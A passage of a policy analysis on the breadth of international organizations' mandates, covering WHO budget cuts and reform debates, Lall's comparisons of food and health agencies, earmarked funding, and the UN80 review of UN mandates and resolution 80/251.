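Baker and colleagues use the African region as a rough stand-in for the poorest countries and say that a real plan should be based on need. The difference matters greatly because the WHO puts Afghanistan, Somalia, Sudan and Yemen in its Eastern Mediterranean region, which would lose 69 per cent under the second plan. The plans now require smaller cuts because the WHO has found more money. With the $420 million gap reported in May 2026, sparing headquarters and the global centers would require an average cut of 14 per cent in the regions.

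The center invited replies and published four of them in a later post with the same title. Zainab Naimy, a former WHO executive officer, argued that global guidance is credible only because country offices know what will work locally. She saw the real trouble at headquarters as departments not working together. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, wanted the WHO to choose its work by results, which occur in countries. For that reason, he noted, the country offices' share of the budget had grown from 39 to 49 per cent over eight years.

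Claire Chaumont, who also used to work at the WHO, agreed that it should do less but thought the brief had confused functions with health problems. The WHO could stay out of field operations on air pollution, for example, and still publish the limits that governments use, as it did in 2021. The brief had called such subjects scope creep. The reply to Chaumont accepted her criticism, provided that the WHO stuck to leadership and public goods. This was a large concession because it means a lean WHO could cover as many subjects as the present one.

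They conceded less to Singer. They replied that past results show what an organization is good at now, not what it could be good at, and that a target such as having a billion people better protected is too distant from the WHO's own work to guide decisions.

Nadia Yakhelef of Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, argued for smaller cuts in the poorest countries. In places such as Sudan and Syria, she said, the WHO is often the only health organization that is always present and that all sides regard as neutral. If it left, outbreaks would go unnoticed where they are most likely to start. She accepted that protecting these countries would mean deeper cuts in richer and more stable ones.

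Other governments have said much the same. At the 2026 Assembly, Botswana, speaking for 47 African states, asked the WHO to preserve its technical expertise and support for country offices. Pakistan warned that a leaner WHO must not end up doing less. Countries naturally defend services they receive, but these countries also have fewer substitutes. A German ministry that wants advice on hospital finance can ask its own institutes, while a ministry in South Sudan may have nobody else to ask.

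Baker and colleagues suggest that donors could pay into a World Bank trust fund, from which poor countries would buy advice wherever they liked. This would work if the money arrived, but international health aid is on course to fall by more than half from its pandemic peak by 2030. Cutting WHO offices would take help away from poor countries with no guarantee that the fund would replace it. Poor countries also gain from the work that the brief would protect, such as WHO quality checks on medicines, which matter most where the national regulator is weak. Nobody has measured whether losing this work or losing the offices' help would do more harm, but the risk of moving too quickly falls mainly on countries that cannot replace the help themselves.

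Some critics think the WHO does too much but don't see narrowing its work as the main remedy. A 2026 article in Think Global Health blames some of the loss of trust in the WHO on the organization taking on too much, and warns it against competing with Africa CDC to deliver supplies. Only one of the article's five reforms concerns scope. The others are a single term for the Director-General, regional directors appointed by the Director-General, a smaller and more powerful board, and much more money from dues.

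### A reform process that leaves mandates alone

In May 2026 the Assembly began a wider review of global health organizations, including Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A joint task force of 14 member states, UN agencies and funding bodies is due to deliver its final report to the Assembly in May 2027. Germany and China chair the task force (Sassmannshausen 2026, *Global Health Architecture*).

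One of the task force's aims is to align the mandates of these organizations with the work the world needs. But under its terms, it will propose "neither revisions to organizational mandates nor specific mergers or consolidations", because those decisions belong to each organization's governing body. It also may not address approaches to particular diseases. The Center for Global Development's writer found no such restriction in the version of the terms that the WHO's board saw in February or in the April consultations, and presumes that it resulted from late lobbying.

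The task force can still describe overlaps and recommend who should coordinate what. It cannot recommend that one organization give up a task to another, which a decision about breadth would require. Blandina (2026), in *WHO: Reforming Global Health Architecture on Whose Terms?*, sees this limit as a concession to organizations whose cooperation the process needs. In Blandina's account, the field became crowded because rich donors preferred to create funds and partnerships in which they had more influence than in the Assembly. Hanrieder found donors doing something similar inside the WHO. If both are right, narrowing the WHO's mandate would not stop the growth in programs, since donors would go on starting them wherever they could control them.

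The process also leaves the WHO's own structure mostly unchanged. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* notes that regional offices answer both to the Director-General and to their own regional committees, and that the joint process does not clearly address this arrangement. This dual accountability slowed the AIDS program in the 1980s and was still in place during the Ebola epidemic.

Seven candidates are competing to succeed Tedros, whose term ends in August 2027. In October 2026, four of them set out plans to reshape the organization and reduce duplication (Arete News, *WHO leadership contenders urge major reform as fiscal crisis deepens*, 2026). When member states questioned four candidates in public on 18 November, none would name a program to end (Sassmannshausen, *WHO Director-General Candidates Put To The Test In First Public Forum*, 2026). Donor governments asked about standards,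 financial discipline and closing redundant programs, while many African, Asian and Latin American delegations asked about matters such as keeping staff.

The other three candidates appeared the next day. Sassmannshausen (2026), in *As WHO Director-General Forum Closes, Contenders Pitch Banks, Science And Discipline*, reports that Indonesia's candidate, Budi Gunadi Sadikin, promised to work with member states to review and rank more than 3,000 WHO resolutions. He also promised joint purchasing of medical products, help for health ministries in raising money from development banks, and a special team for small island states. Spain's María Neira emphasized preventing disease, with a focus on climate, and Hanan Balkhy of Saudi Arabia proposed measurable tests of what the WHO delivers. All seven candidates supported more delivery in countries, which Baker and colleagues would cut first.

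Their caution is understandable, because each country has one vote and most countries receive the WHO's help. In *Are WHO Member States Ready For Fundamental Change?* (2026), Mubashar Sheikh and Ren Minghui, who have worked in and around the WHO for decades, argue that the choice of leader may matter less than what governments are willing to authorize and pay for. Only the Assembly can retire resolutions, although a Director-General can rank them. The Assembly will choose the new leader in May 2027, at the same session where it is due to receive the task force's report and decide on the next increase in dues.

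## Broad and narrow agencies compared, with evidence from food and health

The history of one organization cannot show how it would have done with a narrower mandate. Comparisons between organizations provide somewhat better evidence. Governments have created several agencies to address hunger and several to address disease, some with broad mandates and others with narrow ones, and donors have graded most of them on common scales. If breadth does serious harm, broad agencies should usually score lower than narrow ones that have similar members and work on the same problem.

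The most thorough comparisons are by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), which covers 53 organizations, and *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), which covers 54. Lall focuses on independence from governments. In his view, interference by governments threatens performance more than empire-building by staff does, because states set up an organization to pursue a common goal and are later tempted to use it for their own. Formal rules offer little protection because nobody can enforce them against a powerful member. Organizations protect themselves better by doing work that governments find hard to monitor and by gaining outside partners who will lobby for them.

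### Turning evaluations into scores

Between 2008 and 2018, the governments of Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, along with the Multilateral Organisation Performance Assessment Network (MOPAN), issued 421 sets of ratings for the 54 organizations. Each evaluator used between 2 and 21 indicators, which mostly covered results, financial management, planning and learning from experience. Lall combined each evaluator's indicators into one score, with zero as the average. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the indicators vary together. The evaluators agreed fairly well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.49.

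Lall measured independence in practice using financial records and a survey of senior officials that all 54 organizations answered. An organization gets one point if its staff propose new policies, one if they draft the budget and one if they set the governing body's agenda. It gets up to one more if members decide by majority vote with equal votes, and nothing if they require unanimity. The last two points depend on the share of contributions from non-state sources and the share of income that the organization earns itself. An organization whose staff do all three jobs, whose members decide by consensus, and which gets 20 per cent of its contributions from non-state sources and earns 10 per cent of its income would score 3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 3.3 out of 6.

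A second index applies the same scoring to what the treaty and formal rules allow. The two indices are almost uncorrelated (−0.05). Many organizations whose rules allow majority voting never use it, and staff often write proposals that the rules do not require.

### What the estimates say about breadth

Lall's 2017 article does not include mandate breadth as a variable. Lall controlled for the number of staff, the organization's age and whether it had field offices, and found that performance rose with independence in practice but not clearly with formal independence. On a performance scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.111 for independence in practice (standard error 0.032) and 0.018 for formal independence (standard error 0.022).

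The book measures breadth by the number of issue areas in which an organization is substantially involved. The table gives its main estimates for the average of the evaluators' scores. The last column multiplies each estimate by the standard deviation of the characteristic, to show the difference in score that corresponds to a typical difference between organizations.

| Characteristic | Estimated effect of one unit | Standard error | Effect of a typical difference |
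|---|---|---|---|
| Independence in practice | +0.693 | 0.106 | +0.73 |
| Formal independence | +0.020 | 0.062 | +0.03 |
| Number of issue areas | −0.107 | 0.167 | −0.06 |
| Disagreement among members on foreign policy | −1.290 | 0.718 | −0.15 |

The estimate for the number of issue areas is small and indistinguishable from zero. When Lall analyzed the six evaluators separately, it was positive for three, negative for three, and never statistically significant. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of 0.43 for each extra issue area to a gain of 0.22. Even at the lower end of that range, a typical difference in the number of issue areas would reduce an organization's score by about 0.25, a third of the effect of a typical difference in independence.

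This is only limited evidence against the critics of broad mandates, because the variable mostly doesn't measure what they complain about. Lall counts an issue area when an organization's founding text or mission statement mentions it, at least one department is devoted to it, and the organization makes policy on it. The areas are very wide. All of health counts as one, so the WHO, whose mandate runs from Ebola to mental health, scores 1, and so does Gavi, which pays for vaccines. The measure also doesn't capture whether tasks conflict or lack money. The result suggests that working in several policy fields is no great handicap in itself, but it doesn't show whether the WHO would do better with fewer jobs.

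Both the top and the bottom of the ranking include broad and narrow organizations, which a simple theory of breadth would not predict. The World Bank, one of the broadest organizations in the sample, had the highest average score. The Private Infrastructure Development Group, which has a single specialty, came second, followed by the International Committee of the Red Cross, Gavi and the Bank's private-sector arm. The UN's industrial development agency came last despite its fairly limited subject, but UNESCO, which is broad, was also in the bottom five.

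The evidence that organizations perform worse when their members disagree is somewhat better. The estimated effect of disagreement was negative in all seven of Lall's models, though it was even weakly significant in only three. If members who disagree also tend to write broad mandates, critics may be blaming breadth for harm caused by disagreement.

### Three food agencies in Rome

To look more closely at causes, Lall compared three Rome-based UN agencies that work on food and have almost all the world's governments as members. He coded each as active in two issue areas.

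The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), founded in 1945, has a mandate to improve nutrition, farming and the lives of rural people, and has committees for crops, forests, fisheries and commodities. Its staff compile statistics, help governments negotiate standards, and advise on farming. Governments fund this work through dues and earmarked contributions. They also control the agenda, since committees of state delegates start most proposals and the governing bodies decide by consensus. The FAO's results are hard to measure because a good standard for plant health may help millions of farmers slightly without anyone knowing which ones.

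The World Food Programme delivers food aid, mostly in emergencies, and depends entirely on voluntary contributions. Its staff write nearly all the project proposals, and its board of 36 governments seldom rejects one. It can report exactly what it delivered. Since 2000 it has delivered an average of almost 4 million tonnes of food a year to more than 90 million people.

The International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD) lends and grants money for farming projects in poor rural areas. Governments replenish its funds, but its staff prepare the projects. By 2019 it had helped finance almost 1,000 projects, worth more than $50 billion in total.

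Donors rate the World Food Programme and IFAD well above average and the FAO well below it. The FAO's early history suggests that this is because governments confined it to work that threatened none of them, rather than because it has too much to do. In 1946 its first director-general, John Boyd Orr, proposed a World Food Board that would steady prices, hold an emergency reserve and send surplus food to hungry countries. The United States and Britain defeated the plan. The United States feared for its commercial exports and its freedom to use food aid politically, and Britain feared more expensive imports. Orr complained in his memoirs that hungry people had wanted bread and would get statistics. In 1949 the big food exporters blocked a more modest scheme to sell surpluses cheaply to countries that needed them.

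The FAO has since lost several areas of its work to other bodies. Agricultural research went to a group of specialized institutes, trade questions to the World Trade Organization, and much of the leadership on animal disease to a separate organization. If the breadth of its mandate had been the main problem, these losses should have helped. But in 2007 an independent evaluation found the FAO in a crisis that endangered its future. The FAO's budget was also shrinking in real terms over the same period, which could have hidden any benefit from a narrower mandate.

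The evaluation partly supports the critics of breadth. It found that the FAO spread its money over small projects with little lasting effect, some of them in areas where other organizations had overtaken it. It attributed this to distrust among member states and between some of them and the staff, and to a lack of delegated authority. Only 13 per cent of staff in its main survey thought the organization delegated authority well. Governments that don't trust each other will probably each insist on their own projects, and managers without authority can't refuse them. In that case the scattered work results from political control, and small projects would soon accumulate again under a narrower mandate.

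The World Food Programme began in 1961 as little more than a department of the FAO, set up to use food for both development and emergencies. Many of its early development projects had disappointing results. After the food crisis of the early 1970s, governments widened its mandate to include promoting world food security and put it in charge of a reserve of 500,000 tonnes of grain. Its deliveries grew from 0.9 million tonnes in 1975 to more than 2.3 million in 1990. The wider mandate came with more resources and did no obvious harm to the programme.

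During the Cold War, staff of the World Food Programme began to prevail over powerful members, pushing through projects in Cuba, Nicaragua and Vietnam that the United States disliked. American charities that helped deliver the food lobbied in Washington against political vetoes. In 1991 the programme won control of its own budget and finances from the FAO. Emergency relief meanwhile became a larger part of its work and now accounts for more than 90 per cent of its spending.

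The programme therefore became more specialized and more independent over roughly the same years, so its history alone cannot show which change mattered more. Lall thinks the kind of work it did led to its independence. A board that meets a few times a year has time to review a development project, but it cannot track grain shipments through several ports and a war zone.

His verdict on the two agencies also rests partly on unequal tests. He judges the FAO by the number of undernourished people in the world, which was almost the same in 2015 as in 1996. He judges the World Food Programme by tonnes delivered and people fed, although its mandate also includes reducing hunger. Tonnes delivered and people fed rise when there are more wars, even if the agency's work gets no better. The comparison of administrative costs is also unfair. These costs took about 14 per cent of the FAO's spending in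 the decade after 2007 and about 6 per cent of the World Food Programme's, but an agency that buys and ships wheat will always have a large budget to spread its office costs over.

### Four health agencies in Geneva

Lall then compares the WHO, whose wide mandate and dependence on donors give it little control over its priorities, with three agencies that have far narrower mandates.

UNAIDS, which began work in 1996, coordinates UN agencies' work on AIDS. It collects data, sets targets and advises governments, but has no large fund to distribute. It relies on voluntary contributions, and a board of governments and UN agencies oversees it. Gavi, founded in 2000, pays for vaccines in poor countries. The Global Fund, founded in 2002, gives grants for work on AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Both raise money from governments and private donors, and give charities, companies and other outsiders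 seats on their boards. Gavi can cite more than 820 million children immunized and an estimated 14 million deaths prevented. The WHO and UNAIDS have more trouble proving their worth because it is hard to count the infections that good advice prevented.

The table brings the two comparisons together.

| Agency | Average score | Independence in practice (out of 6) | Issue areas | What it mainly provides |
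|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | −0.84 | 1.22 | 2 | Statistics, standards and advice |
| World Food Programme | 0.81 | 3.53 | 2 | Food |
| IFAD | 0.40 | 3.82 | 2 | Loans and grants for farming |
| WHO | −0.49 | 1.39 | 1 | Standards, alerts and advice |
| UNAIDS | −0.57 | 1.10 | 1 | Coordination, targets and advice |
| Gavi | 1.49 | 3.61 | 1 | Money for vaccines |
| Global Fund | 0.83 | 3.16 | 1 | Grants for three diseases |

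UNAIDS is the most instructive of the seven agencies. It deals with one disease but scores slightly worse than the WHO, which deals with all of them, so a narrow mandate is evidently not enough to impress donors.

Perhaps effectiveness depends on having few functions rather than few subjects. Lall records which of six functions each agency performs, such as brokering agreements, advising governments or allocating money. In health, the WHO performs three, UNAIDS two, and Gavi and the Global Fund one each. This order is closer to the ranking, though UNAIDS is still out of place. The explanation fails in food, because IFAD performs four functions, while the FAO and the World Food Programme perform three each.

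Independence separates the good performers from the bad ones in both groups, but it does not rank the good ones correctly. IFAD is the most independent of the seven agencies but scores lowest of the four that perform well. Lall also chose these agencies because they resembled each other in most respects but differed in performance and independence, so the pattern was partly built into the selection. The statistical results for all 54 organizations are better evidence that the pattern is general.

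### Independence or countable results?

Every agency in the table that scores well distributes food or money, and every one that scores badly mainly advises, coordinates and sets standards. The kind of work therefore explains the ranking just as well as independence does. In the full sample, organizations that broker international agreements also got lower scores from all six evaluators (correlations between −0.25 and −0.65), while those that allocate resources got higher scores (correlations between 0.28 and 0.56).

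Lall argues that this is because governments can monitor negotiations more closely than supply chains, which gives staff who run supply chains more freedom. A simpler explanation is that donors like to see what their money has achieved. A ministry defending its aid budget can tell voters how many children its money vaccinated, but has little to tell them about a well-attended meeting on food standards.

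Lall's statistics do not fully separate these explanations. His main models do not include the kind of work as a separate influence on performance. Because success may earn an organization more freedom, he also used a method that predicts independence from other characteristics, including the kind of work and the number of partnerships. With this method, the estimated effect of independence rose from 0.693 to 0.907. But the method is valid only if the kind of work affects ratings solely through independence, which is false if donors simply favor results they can count.

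The World Food Programme and the United States both deliver food aid, which is easy to count, so the two donors can be compared. Lall cites a study by Christopher Barrett and Kevin Heisey of food aid to 114 countries between 1975 and 1998. The World Food Programme's deliveries responded strongly to how much food a country had available, while direct American aid hardly responded at all. Later work on the 1990s found that the programme's aid also followed poverty and was largely unrelated to donors' political interests. These studies make Lall's argument more convincing, since they suggest that freedom from one government's priorities got food to people who needed it more. They are weaker evidence about an agency such as the FAO, whose main product is advice.

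Independence probably improves an agency's performance, though by less than the raw comparison suggests. Having work that is easy to measure explains some of the difference in agencies' ratings, but perhaps little of the difference in how much good they do. The comparison gives the least support to narrowing an agency's subject matter, which is the remedy critics of mission creep usually propose.

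People who design institutions seem to achieve very little by writing independence into a treaty. By their formal rules, the WHO and UNAIDS are much more independent than Gavi and the Global Fund, scoring 4.0 and 4.5 respectively, against 2.0 each for the other two.

### What narrow agencies cost

Even if Gavi does its own job better than the WHO does its many jobs, a system made up of narrow agencies like Gavi would not necessarily make people healthier. Donors evaluate agencies one at a time and can miss the burdens agencies place on each other.

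Duplication is the most visible of these problems. After the food crisis of the early 1970s, governments that had lost faith in the FAO left it in place and created new bodies around it, including IFAD and a World Food Council to coordinate all the agencies' policies. The World Bank expanded its lending for agriculture, and two other UN agencies increased their technical help to farmers. The FAO, afraid of losing more responsibilities, was slow to cooperate. The World Food Council never gained control over the agencies, and governments suspended it in 1993.

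A specialized agency can also cause harm that its targets don't cover. For decades the World Food Programme mostly shipped food from donor countries, and development experts complained that this could push down local prices and hurt farmers in the places it was helping. Delivering more tonnes counted as success for the programme, while helping farmers was the job of the FAO and IFAD. The programme now buys more than 80 per cent of its food in developing countries, but the change took decades, partly because donors wanted an outlet for their surpluses.

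In health, the usual complaint is that single-disease programs depend on clinics, nurses and laboratories that they do little to build. The WHO's early campaigns against tuberculosis, malaria and yaws fell short. Lall blames the technical, disease-by-disease approach that the United States favored, which ran into drug resistance, high costs and weak local health services. Smallpox was a more suitable target because one dose of a heat-resistant vaccine gave lasting protection, so a campaign could succeed even where health services were weak. Few diseases can be controlled this way. A program for AIDS patients, for example, needs somebody to test them, dispense pills and keep records for the rest of their lives.

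Gavi and the Global Fund have recognized that their original work depends on health systems, and both now also pay to strengthen them. Critics could call this mission creep, but a narrow agency may well broaden its work in order to achieve its original goals.

Finally, some problems are not covered by any specialized agency. AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria and childhood vaccination all have large international funds, while diabetes and high blood pressure do not, although they kill far more people than malaria. Specialized agencies work on the causes that somebody has raised money for. A broad organization can at least notice a neglected problem, even if, like the WHO, it has few flexible funds to spend on it.

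### How donors' conditions affect management

Some of the damage that critics blame on broad mandates may come from funding, since agencies with similar mandates can have very different kinds of income. Reinsberg and Siauwijaya (2024), in *Does earmarked funding affect the performance of international organisations?*, tested this with 64 MOPAN assessments of 32 organizations between 2009 and 2021. They separated outcome performance, meaning useful and lasting results, from process performance, meaning sound planning, management and monitoring rather than the share of tasks an organization completes.

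An increase of one standard deviation in earmarked funding was associated with a fall of more than a third of a standard deviation in process performance. The result held after accounting for differences in organizations' independence. It also held, though with less statistical certainty, when each organization's exposure to earmarking was predicted from the funding of organizations in similar sectors.

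Earmarking takes up staff time. Each donor wants its own reports, and in 2016 the WHO alone wrote 2,301 interim and 699 final reports for individual donors, more than eight a day. Staff also have to keep raising money, and agencies that compete for the same grants have a reason to withhold information from each other. MOPAN linked earmarked funding at UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, to short contracts and a risk of burnout.

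Critics attribute much the same symptoms to an overloaded mandate. But forty earmarked grants could produce all of them in an agency with only one subject, and a flexible budget could help an agency avoid most of them even if it covers many subjects.

However, Reinsberg and Siauwijaya found no effect of earmarking on outcome performance. They had expected one because donors often earmark money for short projects with results that are easy to measure. The extra money may make up for this by letting an agency do more. For example, donors earmark most of the World Food Programme's money and still rate it highly. Emergency food aid suits earmarking better than most work does, because the donor and the agency want much the same thing and can quickly see whether people were fed.

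### What speeds up decisions, and who steers growth

How governments make decisions within an organization also matters, whatever the breadth of its mandate. In *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and colleagues (2022) studied 30 organizations between 1980 and 2011 and measured the yearly growth in the number of decisions each one adopted. Organizations that relied more on majority voting produced more. Where consensus is required, one reluctant member can hold up everyone else. Access for outside groups, such as charities and companies, helped where majority voting was common, and delegating authority to staff or other independent bodies helped where outside groups had good access.

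Their finding that formal design matters does not necessarily conflict with Lall's, because they counted decisions and Lall studied how well donors think organizations perform. An organization can pass resolutions quickly without achieving much. It may even make its own problems worse, since many resolutions add tasks, and an assembly that agrees easily will expand its mandate faster than a deadlocked one.

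Liu's study of job advertisements helps to explain which tasks international organizations add. It found that they follow their most powerful member into new subjects such as climate, and out of them when that member's priorities change. Liu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change after the same event. The Asian Development Bank now presents itself as Asia's climate bank, while the Islamic Development Bank has given the subject less attention. If staff were simply reacting to new problems, organizations with similar mandates should have changed by similar amounts.

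Staff usually initiate an agency's expansion into new areas, but Liu's interviewees recalled that American officials repeatedly warned the International Labour Organization to avoid climate work unrelated to labor and objected when the IMF's leaders wanted to get involved in vaccines.

This complicates Lall's measure of independence. Staff who write every proposal to suit what they think Washington wants would still earn the full three points for controlling policy, the budget and the agenda. Governments may also be most willing to let staff draft proposals when they like what the staff write. Some of the independence that goes with good ratings could therefore reflect trust, which a government may withdraw when its priorities change.

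## The UN's 40,000 resolutions and the attempts to prune them

A powerful government may push an organization into a new subject and later lose interest, but the resolutions it sponsored usually stay in force. Since 1946, the UN General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the bodies under them have adopted more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements, according to the mandate review that the UN published in July 2025. The review was part of the UN80 Initiative, a reform program that António Guterres had launched that March, in the UN's eightieth year.

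### Why mandates outlast their purpose

A government that sponsors a resolution can show allies and campaigners that it has acted, while all 193 members share the cost. A government that proposes ending a mandate offends everyone who still cares about the subject and gets only a tiny share of the saving, so the easiest course is to renew the old text. Since 2010, more than half of the Assembly's resolutions on recurring subjects have repeated over 80 per cent of the previous version. In 2024 the Assembly's agenda had 215 items that come up every year, and about a fifth of them led to no resolution or decision.

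The figure of 40,000 exaggerates the current workload. The UN Secretariat's latest budgets cite nearly 4,000 of these documents as reasons for its programs, and the UN treats those as the active ones. About 50 of the citations refer to mandates that look inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, which had a deadline of 2015. Nearly 70 per cent of the subjects of Assembly resolutions in 1990 were no longer subjects of resolutions in 2024. The number of resolutions adopted each year has also mostly leveled off, after growing sharply in the Assembly in the 1980s and in the Security Council in the 1990s. But resolutions have continued to get longer, and now average more than 3,000 words, almost three times as many as thirty years ago.

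But a mandate does not end when governments stop discussing it. More than 85 per cent of the active documents contain no instructions for review or termination. Critics often propose a sunset clause, which ends a mandate on a set date unless governments renew it. How much this would help depends on how often they renew. Suppose that governments adopt 200 mandates a year, that each lapses after five years, and that they renew a share r of those that fall due. The average mandate then lasts 5/(1 − r) years, and in the long run the number in force is

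200 × 5/(1 − r) = 1,000/(1 − r)

If governments renew half of the mandates, 2,000 will be in force. If they renew nine out of ten, there will be 10,000, two and a half times as many as are active now.

The limited evidence from the UN suggests that governments tend to renew mandates. The UN found that renewal can be the default even where a mandate has clear instructions for review, though it did not compare how long mandates last with and without expiry clauses. Peacekeeping mandates get regular reviews, but the one for the Congo still grew for years. Governments need a reason to drop a task as well as the opportunity a sunset clause provides.

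### Where the money goes

The Assembly increasingly orders new work "within existing resources", while the regular budget, which governments pay through their dues, has hardly grown since 2020.

Meetings and reports also use part of that budget. In 2024 the Secretariat serviced 27,000 meetings and published more than 1,100 reports. The direct costs, such as translation and editing, came to over $360 million, or more than 10 per cent of the regular budget, without counting the time staff spent on research and writing. About 55 per cent of active mandate documents ask for a report. Reports to the three main bodies average 11,300 words, about a third more than the recommended limit. Fixed costs like these can make a long list of small tasks wasteful.

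Voluntary funding divides the work further. Donors earmark most of it, and in 2023 more than 60 per cent of governments' grants were for less than $1 million. About three-quarters of all grant transactions provided only 16 per cent of the voluntary money. In a 2019 agreement called the Funding Compact, governments set a target of putting 30 per cent of voluntary money into pooled funds, which several donors share, but in 2023 the figure was below 10 per cent. In a 2024 UN survey, nearly 40 per cent of governments said they preferred to earmark.

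As at the WHO, cutting resolutions would not change what donors choose to fund, though it could reduce the cost of meetings and reports.

### Who answers for a shared mandate

About half of the development mandates in the Secretariat's budget, and about a third of those on peace and security, are cited by more than one office. When several offices justify their budgets with the same resolution, governments cannot easily tell which one is responsible if no one acts on it. The UN also found that about 60 per cent of its entities lack important parts of the chain that should link their plans and spending to results.

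In July 2026, UN officials showed governments how a new online registry would connect resolutions to budgets. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review*, they used the example of a resolution on sport as a way to keep young people out of crime. The UN's drugs and crime office cites it under a subprogram on justice, along with about 80 other mandates. The program budget for all of them was $1.6 million in 2025, or roughly $20,000 each. The office also receives money from donors, so it may spend much more on some of them. Nobody could work out from the budget what the sport resolution cost or achieved.

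Shared citations are weak evidence of wasted effort, though. Several offices may have to work on the same refugee crisis. Citing an extra resolution also takes no effort, so some of the overlap may exist only in budget documents.

### What the review did not measure

The 2025 review covers how governments create mandates and how officials carry them out and report on them. By design, it does not assess the merits of any mandate. It also does not test whether offices with more mandates get worse results.

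Some of its figures are also easy to overinterpret. Nearly 65 per cent of the reports published in 2024 had fewer than 2,000 downloads, but the UN itself warns that downloads do not prove whether a report is useful. A technical report on peacekeeping finance may have only a few hundred intended readers, and if they all use it in negotiations, it has served its purpose.

Any recent decline in the UN's work could be due to a shortage of money rather than the number of mandates, since an office that lost a fifth of its staff would struggle even with very few tasks. According to the United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026), unpaid dues to the Secretariat and peacekeeping rose from $3.4 billion in 2022 to $6.6 billion in April 2026. Across the UN system, dues and voluntary money that donors had not earmarked fell from 44 per cent of funding in 2011 to 28 per cent in 2024.

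The new registry could help researchers separate these effects. They could compare subprograms with similar budgets and work that cite very different numbers of mandates, and check which ones meet their published targets. Until somebody does this, the review is good evidence that the UN's mandates are hard to track and expensive to service, but not that their number makes the UN less effective.

### Why the 2006 review failed

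The UN has been trying to streamline its mandates since at least 1954. At a summit in 2005, world leaders called for a review of all mandates more than five years old. The Secretary-General's report the next year identified four problems: too much reporting, overlap within and between the bodies that issue mandates, too many offices doing the same work, and too little money for the tasks. The UN says all four have since worsened.

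The 2006 review examined mandates one at a time, an approach the UN now describes as unmanageable. Spending half an hour on each of today's nearly 4,000 active documents would take governments about 2,000 hours, or more than 660 three-hour meetings. Each discussion would also give a mandate's supporters another chance to defend it.

This explanation comes from officials who were proposing a different method. Governments also disagreed about which mandates to include, and a faster procedure would not have settled that disagreement. The United States and other rich countries wanted to cover old mandates that governments had since renewed, while developing countries wanted to leave those out.

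The 2025 review instead looked for system-wide faults, such as missing review clauses and unfunded tasks, and proposed general rules to fix them. Governments can agree more easily to keep resolutions short than to end a particular one. But general rules only postpone the argument over which mandates to end, because somebody eventually has to name them.

### What governments agreed in resolution 80/251

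After six months of talks, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/251 on 31 March 2026. The vote was 168 to 4, with no abstentions, according to the UN press release *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia voted against. Russia, which had asked for the vote, wanted more diplomacy on a sensitive subject, while Nicaragua complained that the process was rushed and gave UN officials too much latitude.

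The UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026) combines firm commitments with a good deal of discretion.

| Subject | What governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals for new mandates | Sponsors must provide a short note on the purpose, existing mandates, likely cost and timetable | The note is for information only and does not restrict negotiations |
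| Reviews | Every new or renewed mandate must have a review clause | Deadlines and indicators; a cycle of three to five years |
| Expiry | Mandates stay valid until completed, expired or ended by governments | Whether to include a retirement clause |
| Money | Governments must fund mandates whose costs the UN cannot absorb | How much the UN can absorb |
| Existing mandates | The Assembly will review its own stock | Whether other UN bodies review theirs |

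The resolution does not make expiry the default, although an earlier Assembly resolution recommended expiry clauses. A review clause only obliges governments to look at a mandate again. If they don't, or can't agree, the mandate continues.

The funding provisions are also in tension. Governments promised to provide the resources that mandates need, but they encouraged the Secretary-General to absorb costs "within existing resources, where appropriate". A government that wants to add a task without paying for it can still argue that the Secretariat should fund it from the existing budget.

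Unless governments decide otherwise, the review of existing mandates exempts those that are in the UN Charter, set universal norms, create institutions, or concern current political situations that affect international peace and security. These exemptions protect the foundations of the UN and probably made agreement easier. They also make it easy to argue that a favored resolution sets a universal norm and should therefore be exempt.

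### Slow progress since May

The Assembly gave the work to a group open to all member states, led by the ambassadors of Norway and Jamaica. The United Nations lists five meetings of the group between 8 May and 16 July 2026. The group has circulated a template for the notes that sponsors must now write, and by late June some governments had begun to use it. Officials were also expanding the registry from about 4,000 documents to more than 40,000.

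The first attempt at pruning produced little. The Secretariat reviewed more than 600 series of reports published between 2023 and 2025, and found that it could combine fewer than 5 per cent of them and change the frequency or format of about 10 per cent. It expected these changes, along with tighter writing, to save about 700,000 words in 2026. Japan's delegate asked what share of the total this was. The 2025 review's figures, 1,100 reports of 11,300 words each, give a total of about 12.4 million words, so the cut would be around 6 per cent. Even if the whole $360 million went on reports and costs fell in proportion, the UN would save about $20 million a year, well under 1 per cent of its regular budget.

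The American delegate called the percentages "a bit underwhelming", and Britain thought more could be done. The method may partly explain the results, because the Secretariat asked more than 20 UN entities, most of which write the reports, to judge whether their own reports overlapped. An office that depends on a report to justify its posts has little reason to call it redundant, and may not know that another office is writing something similar. The Secretariat added its own overall assessment but deferred to these entities on the recommendations.

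Several delegations complained that the Secretariat had not named the reports it wanted to change. Officials replied that they would propose each change when governments next discussed the relevant resolution. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, wanted the working group to consider related reports together. The Secretariat's plan respects each committee's right to decide on its own mandates, but it is close to the one-by-one approach of 2006.

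Governments also disagree about how strict the criteria for ending mandates should be. Pakistan wants a voluntary checklist that sponsors apply to their own resolutions, with mandates retired only as a last resort. The European Union wants governments to consider ending mandates that have met their goals or no longer add value. At the June meeting it suggested a trial on the UN's international days, years and decades, where a mistake would do little harm. In July the co-chairs promised to circulate criteria by the end of the month and discuss them in early September, but described the criteria as tools that each body could adapt.

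On 3 September Guterres urged governments to deepen the reforms and said that UN80 had reached the stage of decisions and implementation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls on states to carry forward UN80 Initiative* (2026). The working group has until the end of April 2027 to finish, so his successor will be in office for the last four months of its work.

### Streamlining as a way to cut

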